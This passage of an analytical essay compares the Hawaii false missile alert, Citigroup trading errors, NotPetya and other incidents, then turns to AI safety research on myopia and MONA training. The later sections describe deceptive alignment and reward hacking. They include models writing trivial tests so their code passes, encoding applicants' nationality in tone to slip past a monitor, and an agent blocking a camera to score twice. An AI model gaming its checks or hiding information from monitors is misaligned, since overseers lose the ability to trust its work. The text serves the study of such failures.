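Hawaii had also recently made warnings easier to send, because it feared a North Korean missile. Hara reports that in December 2017 the agency began using a single button for all the state's sirens, which the counties had previously activated separately. That month it replaced its cumbersome alert software with a simpler program. The state's internal inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reports that staff received only basic training on the program and that many thought the training inadequate. The simpler program could save time in an attack,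 but it also made a mistaken alert easier to send.

### The drill at the change of shift

The agency often ran missile drills without telling the warning officers, so that the drills would be more like a real attack. In each drill, a supervisor telephoned the room and pretended to be Pacific Command. Staff then worked through a checklist. They only pretended to sound the sirens, but they used the real alert software, choosing a test message that would stop at FEMA's gateway.

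*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's preliminary account of the events of 13 January. The midnight shift had completed one drill without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another during the 8:00 shift change, so the day shift could practise at a difficult moment. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing officers, and so was not in position to supervise when it began.

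At 8:05 the midnight supervisor called the room and played a recording. It began with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the drill script required, but then departed from the script by using wording from a real alert, including "this is not a drill". It ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone.

The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The program displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes". A minute later the alarm sounded on the officer's phone, and the people in the room learned that the alert had reached the public.

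### Thirty-seven minutes from discovery to correction

The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and the agency told Pacific Command and the Honolulu police at 8:10. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, instructing carriers and broadcasters to stop repeating the message. The cancellation did not remove the message from phones that already had it, and it included no notice that the alert was false.

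The agency posted its first public correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. Governor David Ige shared it at 8:24 and later said he had not known his Twitter password. Meanwhile, staff were phoning county officials and broadcasters, and calls from the public were jamming the agency's lines.

At 8:27, staff met to decide what kind of official message they could use for a correction. They called FEMA at 8:30 and got through on the second attempt, and FEMA agreed within 45 seconds. Oliveira found that they had not needed to ask. An official began writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out to phones, radio and television at 8:45.

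The checklist had no step for a false alert, and the software had no correction ready to send. Oliveira reports that the agency's planning staff had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and concluded that one would have prevented the delay. Staff could probably have sent it at 8:12, when they cancelled the alert.

### What harm did it do?

Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and, on an average day, 200,000 visitors. If all of them had believed the alert for 38 minutes, they would have spent about a million person-hours expecting a missile. The true figure was lower because some people never received the alert and others learned sooner that it was false. If everyone had believed the alert until a correction at 8:12, the total would have been about 130,000 person-hours. In the model, the agency's slow response increased *f*, the share of the damage ceiling that the error reached.

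University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets that 14,830 people in Hawaii posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. The anxiety they expressed rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, and for some it stayed high for at least two days. The researchers used the earlier tweets as a baseline, but Twitter users may not represent everyone in the state.

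Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told a House subcommittee that the alert caused "widespread panic". A survey of island residents, summarised in University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, suggests otherwise. Most respondents looked for more information and checked what other people were doing instead of immediately seeking shelter.

People looking for information overloaded the agency's website and the phone networks. Hara found that the website received over 40,000 hits in the first three minutes and that its servers crashed five minutes later. Mobile networks were so busy that key officials could not reach one another. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) reports that many 911 calls did not connect, which could have harmed people with unrelated emergencies.

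At least one person came close to dying. James Sean Shields, then 51, was driving to the beach with Brenda Reichel when the alert arrived, according to Civil Beat's *$275,000 for heart attack caused by false missile alert* (2025). His lawsuit said his chest pains began just after he texted his son and daughter that he loved them. He went into cardiac arrest at the hospital, and surgery saved his life. A cardiologist serving as an expert for Shields and Reichel called the alert a substantial contributing factor. The state agreed in 2025 to pay $275,000, subject to the legislature's approval. It had settled no other claim over the alert.

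The effect on later warnings is harder to judge. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) found that mistrust of the authorities became a theme on Twitter after the correction. According to the University of Georgia's summary, false alarms generally don't lead people to ignore later warnings, but respondents in Hawaii said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a missile warning.

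The alert had no obvious way to provoke a military response. The state gets its missile warnings from Pacific Command, which already knew there had been no launch when the agency called at 8:10. The officer's access point reached almost everyone in Hawaii, but it sent no information to the people who would have had to respond to an attack.

### The officer meant to send it

On the day of the alert, Governor Ige said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, 2018). That would have been a slip, in which someone means to do one thing and does another. But the officer said in a written statement that they had believed the attack was real. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley cautioned in January that investigators could not fully judge whether the statement was true, though he noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". By April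 the FCC had accepted the officer's account, concluding in its final report that the officer "intended to initiate a real-world emergency alert" (quoted in Murthy and colleagues).

So the officer sent the alert on purpose and meant well. Clicking "yes" would have been right if a missile had been on its way. Because the officer falsely believed one was, wanting to protect people was a reason to send the alert. The officer's good intent also didn't limit how far the message went. Someone who wanted to terrify the state, or who had hijacked the terminal, could have sent the same words to the same phones.

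Oliveira reports that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Colleagues had been concerned about the officer's work for over ten years, and some were uncomfortable having the officer on a two-person team. However, these statements come from co-workers, in an inquiry by an employer that had already dismissed the officer. The recording also did contain the misleading phrase. Hara also blamed middle managers for not dealing properly with poor performance or telling senior leaders about it.

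If the reports are accurate, the officer's history helps explain why the error happened, but not why it reached the whole state. That history is relevant to *p*, the probability of an error. An officer with a perfect record would have alerted the same phones by choosing the same message.

The other warning officers recognised the drill because they had heard "exercise". One of them was responsible for the sirens and only pretended to sound them. If one of these colleagues had been at the alert terminal, the public would probably have received no alert. This is good evidence that competence affects risk, because the officers all heard the same recording in the same room at the same time.

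The FCC concluded that frequent drills without proper safeguards had also made a false alert more likely. The State Warning Point had practised the missile checklist 26 times before, and Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that six of the agency's drills took place in the eight days before the alert. Practice may make officers more reliable, but each drill on the live system is another chance to send a false alert. If an officer had a one in 100 chance of mistaking any given drill for an attack and sending a live alert, the chance of at least one false alert over 27 drills would be about 24%.

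### What a second person could have prevented

The FCC considered the lack of a second person's confirmation the most important missing safeguard. Hawaii's emergency management agency did not require the officer to check with a colleague or get a supervisor's approval before sending a missile alert. According to Hara, however, some shifts did require two people. The software did not enforce a two-person rule on any shift.

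McGinnis told the senators that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer believed the attack was real. If each officer independently has a one in 100 chance of mistaking a drill for an attack, both will make that mistake in one drill in 10,000. Over 27 drills, requiring the second approval lowers the chance of a false alert from about 24% to about 0.3%.

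But officers may not make their mistakes independently. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", it might have fooled everyone in the room. A second officer who trusts the first would also add little protection, and waiting for approval could delay the warning in a real attack. On 13 January, though, the other officers had already worked out for themselves that it was an exercise, and one of them only needed an opportunity to say so.

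Requiring two people to send an alert also changes access, because one officer can no longer send it alone, though an alert can still reach just as many phones. Like Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule, this protects against both confusion and malice.

The FCC also criticised the agency for using the same screens and login for tests and live alerts. The confirmation question was the same for both and did not show the text about to go out. Other agencies commonly put live alerts behind a separate login choice or in a separate application, and some software marks tests with colours or watermarks.

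These measures work best against slips. Oliveira recommended that the program ask whether the user wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That question might stop someone who had meant to choose the test, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would still have answered "yes". Hara recommended holding drills on a separate computer, which might have helped more, because being sent to the practice machine would have been another sign that the attack was not real. But an officer who missed that sign could still have gone to the live terminal.

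The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it. Hawaii's agency began requiring two officers to approve every test and live alert, which should reduce *p*. It also prepared a correction message, which should reduce *f*. Neither change reduces the damage ceiling, *A*. Another change may have raised it slightly. Some broadcasters had not relayed the false alert because their equipment was not set to forward such messages automatically, and McGinnis said that in future it would be set to do so. This would help in a real attack but would also spread another false alert further.

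## Does access still explain the damage when ability and intent vary?

The CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and Hawaii accidents are well known because the damage was large, and an error can do large damage only where its access allows it. Any collection of the largest accidents will therefore seem to support the claim that access sets the damage, even if access explains little of why one error does more damage than another.

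None of the actors in the three accidents meant any harm, so the accidents are also weak evidence about intent. A fairer test needs errors that did little damage and at least one actor who intended serious harm.

### Errors that few people remember

Lists of disasters usually leave out small errors. The Loop, a politics blog, describes a database of cyber catastrophes that includes only events costing at least $800 million. Such a list can show what large losses have in common, but not how often the same conditions lead to small ones.

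Regulators sometimes reveal the small errors. After a large trading error at Citigroup's London broker in May 2022, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority examined the firm's record since 2018. Its *Final Notice* (2024) describes three earlier mistakes. In May 2018, staff bought two million shares for a client without making the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In November 2020, a software change put the wrong price limits on a basket of shares, causing a minor loss. In May 2021, a program began generating orders for a single stock about 600 times a second and had produced 1,066,493 before an IT team stopped it.

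The 2021 Citigroup fault resembles Knight's. In both cases, a program with a live connection to an exchange kept producing orders, and the control that should have caught it wasn't working. But Knight lost over $460 million, while the regulator mentions no loss in its account of Citigroup's fault. If few of Citigroup's orders became trades, that would explain the difference. Either way, similar errors at similar access points can reach very different shares of the damage ceiling, so *f* can vary a great deal while *A* stays about the same.

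### Citigroup's basket order and its $81 trillion credit

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had separate boxes for the basket's value and for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, gives these figures in its *Final Notice* (2024) against the firm.

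Lack of ability doesn't seem to have been the cause. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes a regulator's description of the trader as "experienced", and the trader did check the total. But that field relied on a price feed that was down that morning, so the software multiplied the units by minus one instead of the price. The field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The software then listed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. The rest came from hard blocks, which no trader can override, and which cancelled $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

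The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by limiting the trader's access, while the soft blocks relied on the trader's attention and stopped none of it.

Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells shares in small slices over the day. Automatic checks suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade. At 9:07 the trader saw in a risk report that an unexpected position was growing and cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending the order. Two monitoring teams failed to raise the alarm in that time.

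By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended but only 0.3% of the mistaken order. The firm lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close.

The closest comparison is with Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York, which had a hard block on the total value of a basket. The bank introduced that block in 2013, and the limit stood at $4 billion in 2022. London had only a soft block on the total. The FCA concluded that a hard block of this kind would have cancelled the whole order. The same slip by the same trader would probably have cost nothing in New York, because the order was 111 times the limit there. The limit would do less against smaller errors, since a mistaken basket worth $3 billion, more than 50 times what the trader intended, would have been under it.

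The FCA added that a hard block reduces the risk of someone deliberately abusing the system to commit a crime. A soft block gives little protection against that, because a person who meant to send the order would override it.

In April 2024 Citigroup made a far larger mistake, crediting a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, citing the Financial Times, reports that two employees missed the error and a third noticed it an hour and a half after the bank had processed the payment. The bank reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes Citigroup's statement that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts and that a payment of this size could not have been executed.

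The sum was about 180 times as large as the mistaken basket order, and the error took longer to correct, but it cost the customer and the bank nothing. In a smaller error that Lake also describes, Citigroup wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020 instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, which led to a two-year legal battle. The damage depended less on the size of the error than on whether it could affect anyone outside the bank before somebody corrected it.

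The comparison has two weaknesses. An impossible sum like $81 trillion is easier to catch than a plausible one, so a mistaken credit of $81 million might have gone further. The claim that other controls would have stopped the payment also comes from the bank itself. But Citigroup has recovered from other large errors. According to CBS News, it had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Lake explains that in a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money.

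### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya began spreading from Ukraine. Like the faulty CrowdStrike file, it arrived through a trusted company's software updates. But the people who sent it meant to do damage, so comparing the two helps show what intent adds.

The updates were for M.E.Doc, a program that firms doing business in Ukraine use to send tax and invoice data to the government. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), an insurance case decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, gives a detailed account. By April 2017, intruders had access to M.E.Doc's source code and to the system that distributed its updates. They added backdoors to the updates, which let them run their own code on customers' networks. The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that automatically checked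 for updates and received the altered ones.

NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's worldwide network within 90 seconds of the first infection. The total was about 20,000 after five minutes and eventually passed 40,000.

One machine infected with NotPetya could be enough to affect a whole network (Microsoft, 2017). The malware collected login details from that machine, searched the network for other machines, used the stolen logins to copy itself to them, and ran itself there with ordinary administration tools. It could also exploit two flaws in Windows file sharing on machines that lacked a March 2017 security update.

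There is no reliable count of the machines NotPetya affected worldwide. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives an early Microsoft figure of fewer than 20,000, over 70% of them in Ukraine. That figure must be too low, since Merck alone had twice as many affected machines. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Merck and Maersk together had roughly 90,000 affected machines, about a hundredth of the 8.5 million that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. Even if NotPetya's true total were ten times that, the CrowdStrike accident would have affected more than nine times as many computers.

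NotPetya did much more harm to each machine, encrypting files and leaving the computer inoperable. It also displayed a ransom demand, but the experts in the Merck case agreed that most users could not recover their files. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

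The incidents can be roughly compared by cost per machine. Merck's insurance claim was for $1.4 billion (SecurityWeek, *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*), or about $35,000 for each infected machine. ITPro put Maersk's cost at $250 million or more, and Fortune (2018) put it at up to $300 million, which is $5,000 or $6,000 for each machine it reinstalled. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $5.4 billion, or about $640 for each of the 8.5 million computers. The true figure is higher, because the estimate covers only part of the Fortune 500 while the computer count is worldwide, but it would have to be about eight times as high to match Maersk's.

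Recovery time is less informative because the two recoveries involved very different work. Maersk rebuilt its systems in ten days, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days after the faulty update. According to Supply Chain Dive, Maersk's chairman said that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months and that the company's volume fell by 20% during the work. CrowdStrike customers usually had to delete one file from each machine.

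Access, as well as intent, affected how much harm NotPetya did to each machine. Microsoft found that the malicious program tried to overwrite the code that starts the computer only if it was running with the highest privileges, so it did less to a machine on which it had less access.

Intent doesn't fully explain NotPetya's reach either. The UK and US governments blamed Russia for the attack, and in 2020 an American grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers. If Russia was responsible, it presumably didn't mean to hit its own largest oil producer, Rosneft, which was among the victims. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2021) describes an attack that "inadvertently spread beyond its original target".

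Still, the attackers' aims and skill increased the attack's reach. An honest mistake in an M.E.Doc update might have crashed Merck's server in Ukraine, but it would not have stolen logins and used them on 40,000 other machines. The attackers turned access to one server into authority over much of a worldwide network. They also limited the spread, perhaps without meaning to. Neowin reports that each infected machine restarted after a fixed time, 60 minutes by default, and could not spread the program after that.

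### A hoax and two honest false alarms

Emergency alerts allow a comparison between a dishonest actor with little access and well-meaning actors with a great deal. On 11 February 2013, intruders took over the alert equipment of a few American television stations, including one in Great Falls, Montana. They interrupted programmes with a warning that the dead were rising and attacking the living. The hoax took little skill because the stations had connected the equipment to the internet without changing the factory passwords.

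Each device could interrupt only its own station and any others set to relay its alerts. But the hoax spread once by accident, when a radio station in Wisconsin played a recording of it the next morning and the alert tones triggered the warning on a local television station.

On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county officials prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the west of the county. The warning went to all of Los Angeles County, which has nearly 10 million residents. *Sounding the Alarm* (2025), a report by the office of the California congressman Robert Garcia, found that staff had marked the correct area, but that the alert software failed to pass its outline to the federal gateway, the same one Hawaii's agency had used, and did not warn staff that the outline was missing. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

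The people who wanted to deceive the public reached the audiences of a few stations. Officials trying to protect a few neighbourhoods in Los Angeles reached far more people, about seven times the population of Hawaii. The Los Angeles staff had read the situation correctly, unlike the officer in Hawaii, but they and the officer were both connected to the gateway.

The harm to each person probably depended mostly on what the alert said and whether that person believed it. A missile warning is more frightening than advice to prepare for evacuation, and few people would believe a warning about zombies. But the intruders could have used the same equipment to send a believable warning about a chemical leak. The hoax is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a sender intent on hurting people could do to each viewer.

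### Does reach follow access, and harm follow intent?

| Case | Aim | Access point | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup credit, 2024 | Benign | Internal ledger | One customer's account | Reversed in hours, without loss |
| Citigroup basket, 2022 | Benign | Order system connected to exchanges | $1.4 billion of shares sold | Cancelled in 14 minutes, with $48 million lost |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Benign | Update channel to a kernel driver | 8.5 million computers | About 99% of sensors online after ten days |
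| NotPetya, 2017 | Harmful | Update channel for accounting software, then stolen logins | Over 40,000 machines at Merck alone | Most users could not recover their files |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Benign | State alert terminal | Most phones in a state of 1.4 million people | Corrected after 38 minutes |
| Los Angeles alert, 2025 | Benign | County alert software | A county of nearly 10 million people | Corrected after about 20 minutes |
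| "Zombie" alert, 2013 | Hoax | Alert equipment at single stations | Audiences of a few stations | No known lasting damage |

One way to read the table is that access determines how many people or machines an action reaches, while intent determines how badly it harms each one and for how long. The part about reach holds up fairly well. Well-meaning actors with very broad access had the widest reach, and the hoax reached few people because the intruders had little access. NotPetya is the exception, because it gained most of its access after the initial infection.

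How long the harm lasts depends less closely on intent. Citigroup could reverse the ledger entry because both accounts were its own. It could not simply take back the $1.4 billion of shares, because other investors had bought them. Knight had the same problem with its unwanted trades. Those losses were permanent although nobody had meant any harm. In Hawaii, the delay depended largely on whether anyone had prepared a correction. So whether people can undo an error depends partly on the access point and partly on the organisation around it.

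Intent seems to matter most for the harm to each machine. The CrowdStrike fault happened to leave files recoverable, but an attacker with the same kernel access could have chosen to destroy them. In the model's terms, a malicious actor tends to push *f* towards 1. Malice also changes *p*, because an attacker who controlled the update channel would not need to wait for a mistake, whereas CrowdStrike had sent out updates for a decade without an incident like the one in 2024.

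The evidence for this is thin, however, because it rests mainly on NotPetya and CrowdStrike, which happened seven years apart and affected different organisations. Merck's cost per machine was also about six times Maersk's, although the same malicious program hit both. Some of the gap between the attack and the accident must therefore come from what the victims used their computers for.

### Perrow's rival explanation

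The sociologist Charles Perrow explained disasters by how a system fits together, rather than by who acted or from where. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few substitutes if something fails.

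A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

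The Citigroup basket order fits this account well. The price feed's failure made the value field show the number the trader expected. The soft block on the basket's total value produced a warning, but the warning could not show the total without market data. Both checks needed the missing market data, though they had looked independent. The list of 711 warnings also shows how adding safety messages can hide the ones that matter.

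Coupling explains the contrast between Citigroup's two errors about as well as access does. The basket order began producing trades within minutes, while the $81 trillion stayed in a ledger for hours without triggering anything else. A follower of Perrow could argue that a dangerous access point is simply a place where the coupling is tight.

NotPetya is further evidence that coupling affects damage. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption spread from the firms the attack hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Customers could be harmed without having an infected computer, so a count of infected machines misses much of the damage.

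Hawaii is a worse fit. The alert system was tightly coupled, since phones sounded within seconds and nobody in between could question the message, but the failure involved little complexity. An officer misunderstood a drill, and the system worked as its designers intended.

Perrow's theory mostly explains parts of the access claim rather than competing with it. Complexity helps to explain why errors happen and go unnoticed, which affects *p* and *f*. Tight coupling helps to explain why some access points have such high ceilings, because many things depend on them and nothing in between can interrupt the effects. Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) recommends something close to a limit on blast radius: breaking up concentrations of people, hazardous materials and economic power so that natural disasters, accidents and attacks all have smaller targets.

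Access and coupling are still different things, and the basket order shows that reducing either one alone could limit the damage. New York's hard block would have reduced the trader's access without changing how tightly European markets were coupled. The selling algorithm loosened the coupling by spreading the sales over a day, but the trader could still submit the same order.

Perrow's theory raises a practical difficulty for the access claim, because people in a complex system may be unable to work out beforehand what an action from a given point could set off. A list of permissions at Merck would probably not have shown that an update to Ukrainian tax software could disable 40,000 machines. Access still set a limit on the damage, but people could not use that limit to plan precautions without knowing roughly what it was.

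### Which version of the claim survives?

The weakest version of the claim, that access limits the damage, holds as long as access includes everything an actor could gain access to along the way. A limit based only on M.E.Doc's direct permissions would have been far too low for NotPetya.

The actor's traits make some difference to risk, so the strongest version of the access claim is false. NotPetya did far more harm per machine than the CrowdStrike file, and its creators' skill let it spread well beyond the computers that ran M.E.Doc. Ability also mattered in London, where the trader who made the mistake was the one who caught it. At that point, another $24.6 billion of orders could still have been executed.

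The intermediate claim, that access explains the size of the damage better than the actor's traits do once an error has happened, holds only in a narrower form. It holds reasonably well for how far an error spreads when the actor means no harm and cannot extend their own access. An experienced trader, a confused warning officer, and a careful one in Los Angeles all had effects far beyond what they intended, and how far those effects spread depended mostly on what their terminals were connected to. The claim holds less well for the total damage, which also depends on how soon somebody notices the error and whether anyone can undo it.

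## What do advocates of myopic and goal-less AI claim?

The intruders behind NotPetya had access to M.E.Doc's systems for weeks before they released their destructive program. Researchers who propose myopic or non-agentic AI mostly want to prevent something similar, where an AI behaves well while its developers are watching and later pursues an aim of its own. A myopic agent would give no weight to later outcomes, and a non-agentic AI would have no aim to pursue. Advocates make more limited claims for these designs than the word "safe" might suggest.

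### The button test

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a post co-written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, considers agents that give no weight to future rewards. It is mainly about deceptive alignment, in which an AI with the wrong goal behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it without changing that goal. Such an AI gives up something now to get more of what it wants later, so an agent that never makes such trades should have no reason to deceive anyone.

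The post illustrates this with a one-button game. Pressing the button gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. Over ten episodes, an agent that always pressed would gain 10 points and lose 90, while one that never pressed would finish with zero, so a far-sighted agent doesn't press. A myopic agent does, because it considers only the current episode, where any penalty comes from an earlier press it can't undo.

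The researchers want the agent that presses the button, even though it scores badly. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up a point now for a later benefit, and deceptive alignment depends on the same kind of trade.

The post then describes four ways in which a myopic agent might not press the button. One is superrationality, in which an agent assumes that others who think alike will choose alike. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it scores 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it scores 0. Refraining looks nine points better, even though the agent cares only about the current episode.

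An agent may also be unsure where it is in the sequence. Suppose a press earns the agent one point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step expects to lose more than it gains, so it doesn't press. Similarly, an AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or already deployed might deceive because the benefit could be immediate.

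In the post's third case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One ends the game and gives the agent 1 point, while the other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. Even a myopic agent, which seems to gain nothing from the second button, might choose it because it could be a simulation that the earlier agent is running to decide whether to let it exist. Choosing that button could then improve its chances. A deployed AI that reasoned like this might serve the goals of its past versions.

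The last problem is that myopia limits how far ahead an agent looks but not which goals it can have. An agent could have the immediate goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions would follow from some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. According to the post, this is unlikely to matter in practice, because training would have to arrive at an unusually complicated goal.

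The first three problems arise only if the agent reasons about its copies, its place in a sequence or simulations of itself. The post suggests building agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that ignores all three. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close. But an agent using it would often do worse in these games than one that reasoned differently, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

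A myopic agent can also do deliberate harm within the current episode. If its reward is an overseer's approval, it has an immediate incentive to tamper with the overseer. The post's example is altering a person's brain chemistry.

In another of the post's examples, an agent makes an honest mistake. It is trying to imitate people, sees somebody buy paperclips, wrongly concludes that people generally want to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. It has deceived nobody and is not waiting for a later reward. According to the post, myopia "does not contribute to capability robustness", meaning that it does not help an agent stay competent. The hope is only that it will help to produce agents that try to do what people intended. In the model's terms, myopia might lower the part of *p* that comes from deception, but it would not change the chance of an honest mistake.

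### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

Developers can choose what to reward, but they cannot directly set an AI's concern for the future to zero. According to the post, myopic training might not produce an agent that thinks myopically.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that training can produce myopic behaviour. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same task with different rewards. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to full planning, while rewarding immediate progress produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. Models that received rewards along the way still behaved like planners when those rewards left the best overall strategy unchanged, so frequent rewards alone did not make them short-sighted. The experiment measured behaviour on the task,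 so it is weaker evidence about how such a model would act in unfamiliar situations.

### How MONA replaces later rewards with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method developed at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that require at least two steps. For example, an early step might disable the check that would have exposed a later one. People may not notice such hacks because each step can look harmless.

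In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The ordinary method credits each action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own:

credit for the action at step *t* = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an overseer's approval, *a*ₜ:

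credit for the action at step *t* = *r*ₜ + *a*ₜ

The overseer bases its approval on a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The AI can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for a program that passed them. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are equally correct, but the program passes six of the ten thorough tests and all ten trivial ones. The second reward is then 0.6 with the thorough set and 1.0 with the trivial set. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits the extra 0.4 to the trivial tests as well as to the program, so the model learns to write trivial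 tests. MONA credits the 0.4 only to the program.

The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Ordinary training produced high rewards, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower rewards but better programs. The two methods differed only in whether the second reward affected the credit for the first step.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in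 the tone of its rewrites, describing an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its decisions.

The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid nationality after ordinary training. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject.

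The third experiment was a game on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with another box. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

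### What MONA leaves open

MONA depends on approval that is independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model finish each loan application and used its result as the approval, the hidden signals returned. The model being trained had learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer to control the approval it gets now.

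MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA is also likely to reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

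Farquhar and colleagues write in an appendix headed "No Guarantees" that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but an agent might still do it even if the training works perfectly. The first step of a hack might happen to earn a high reward by itself. In the grid game, an agent might block the camera because that move won approval for some unrelated reason, and then find that it can get a second reward. They regard stumbling on a hack as much less dangerous than searching for one. They also give a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points and one looking two steps ahead ends on −91, so looking further ahead does not always earn more.

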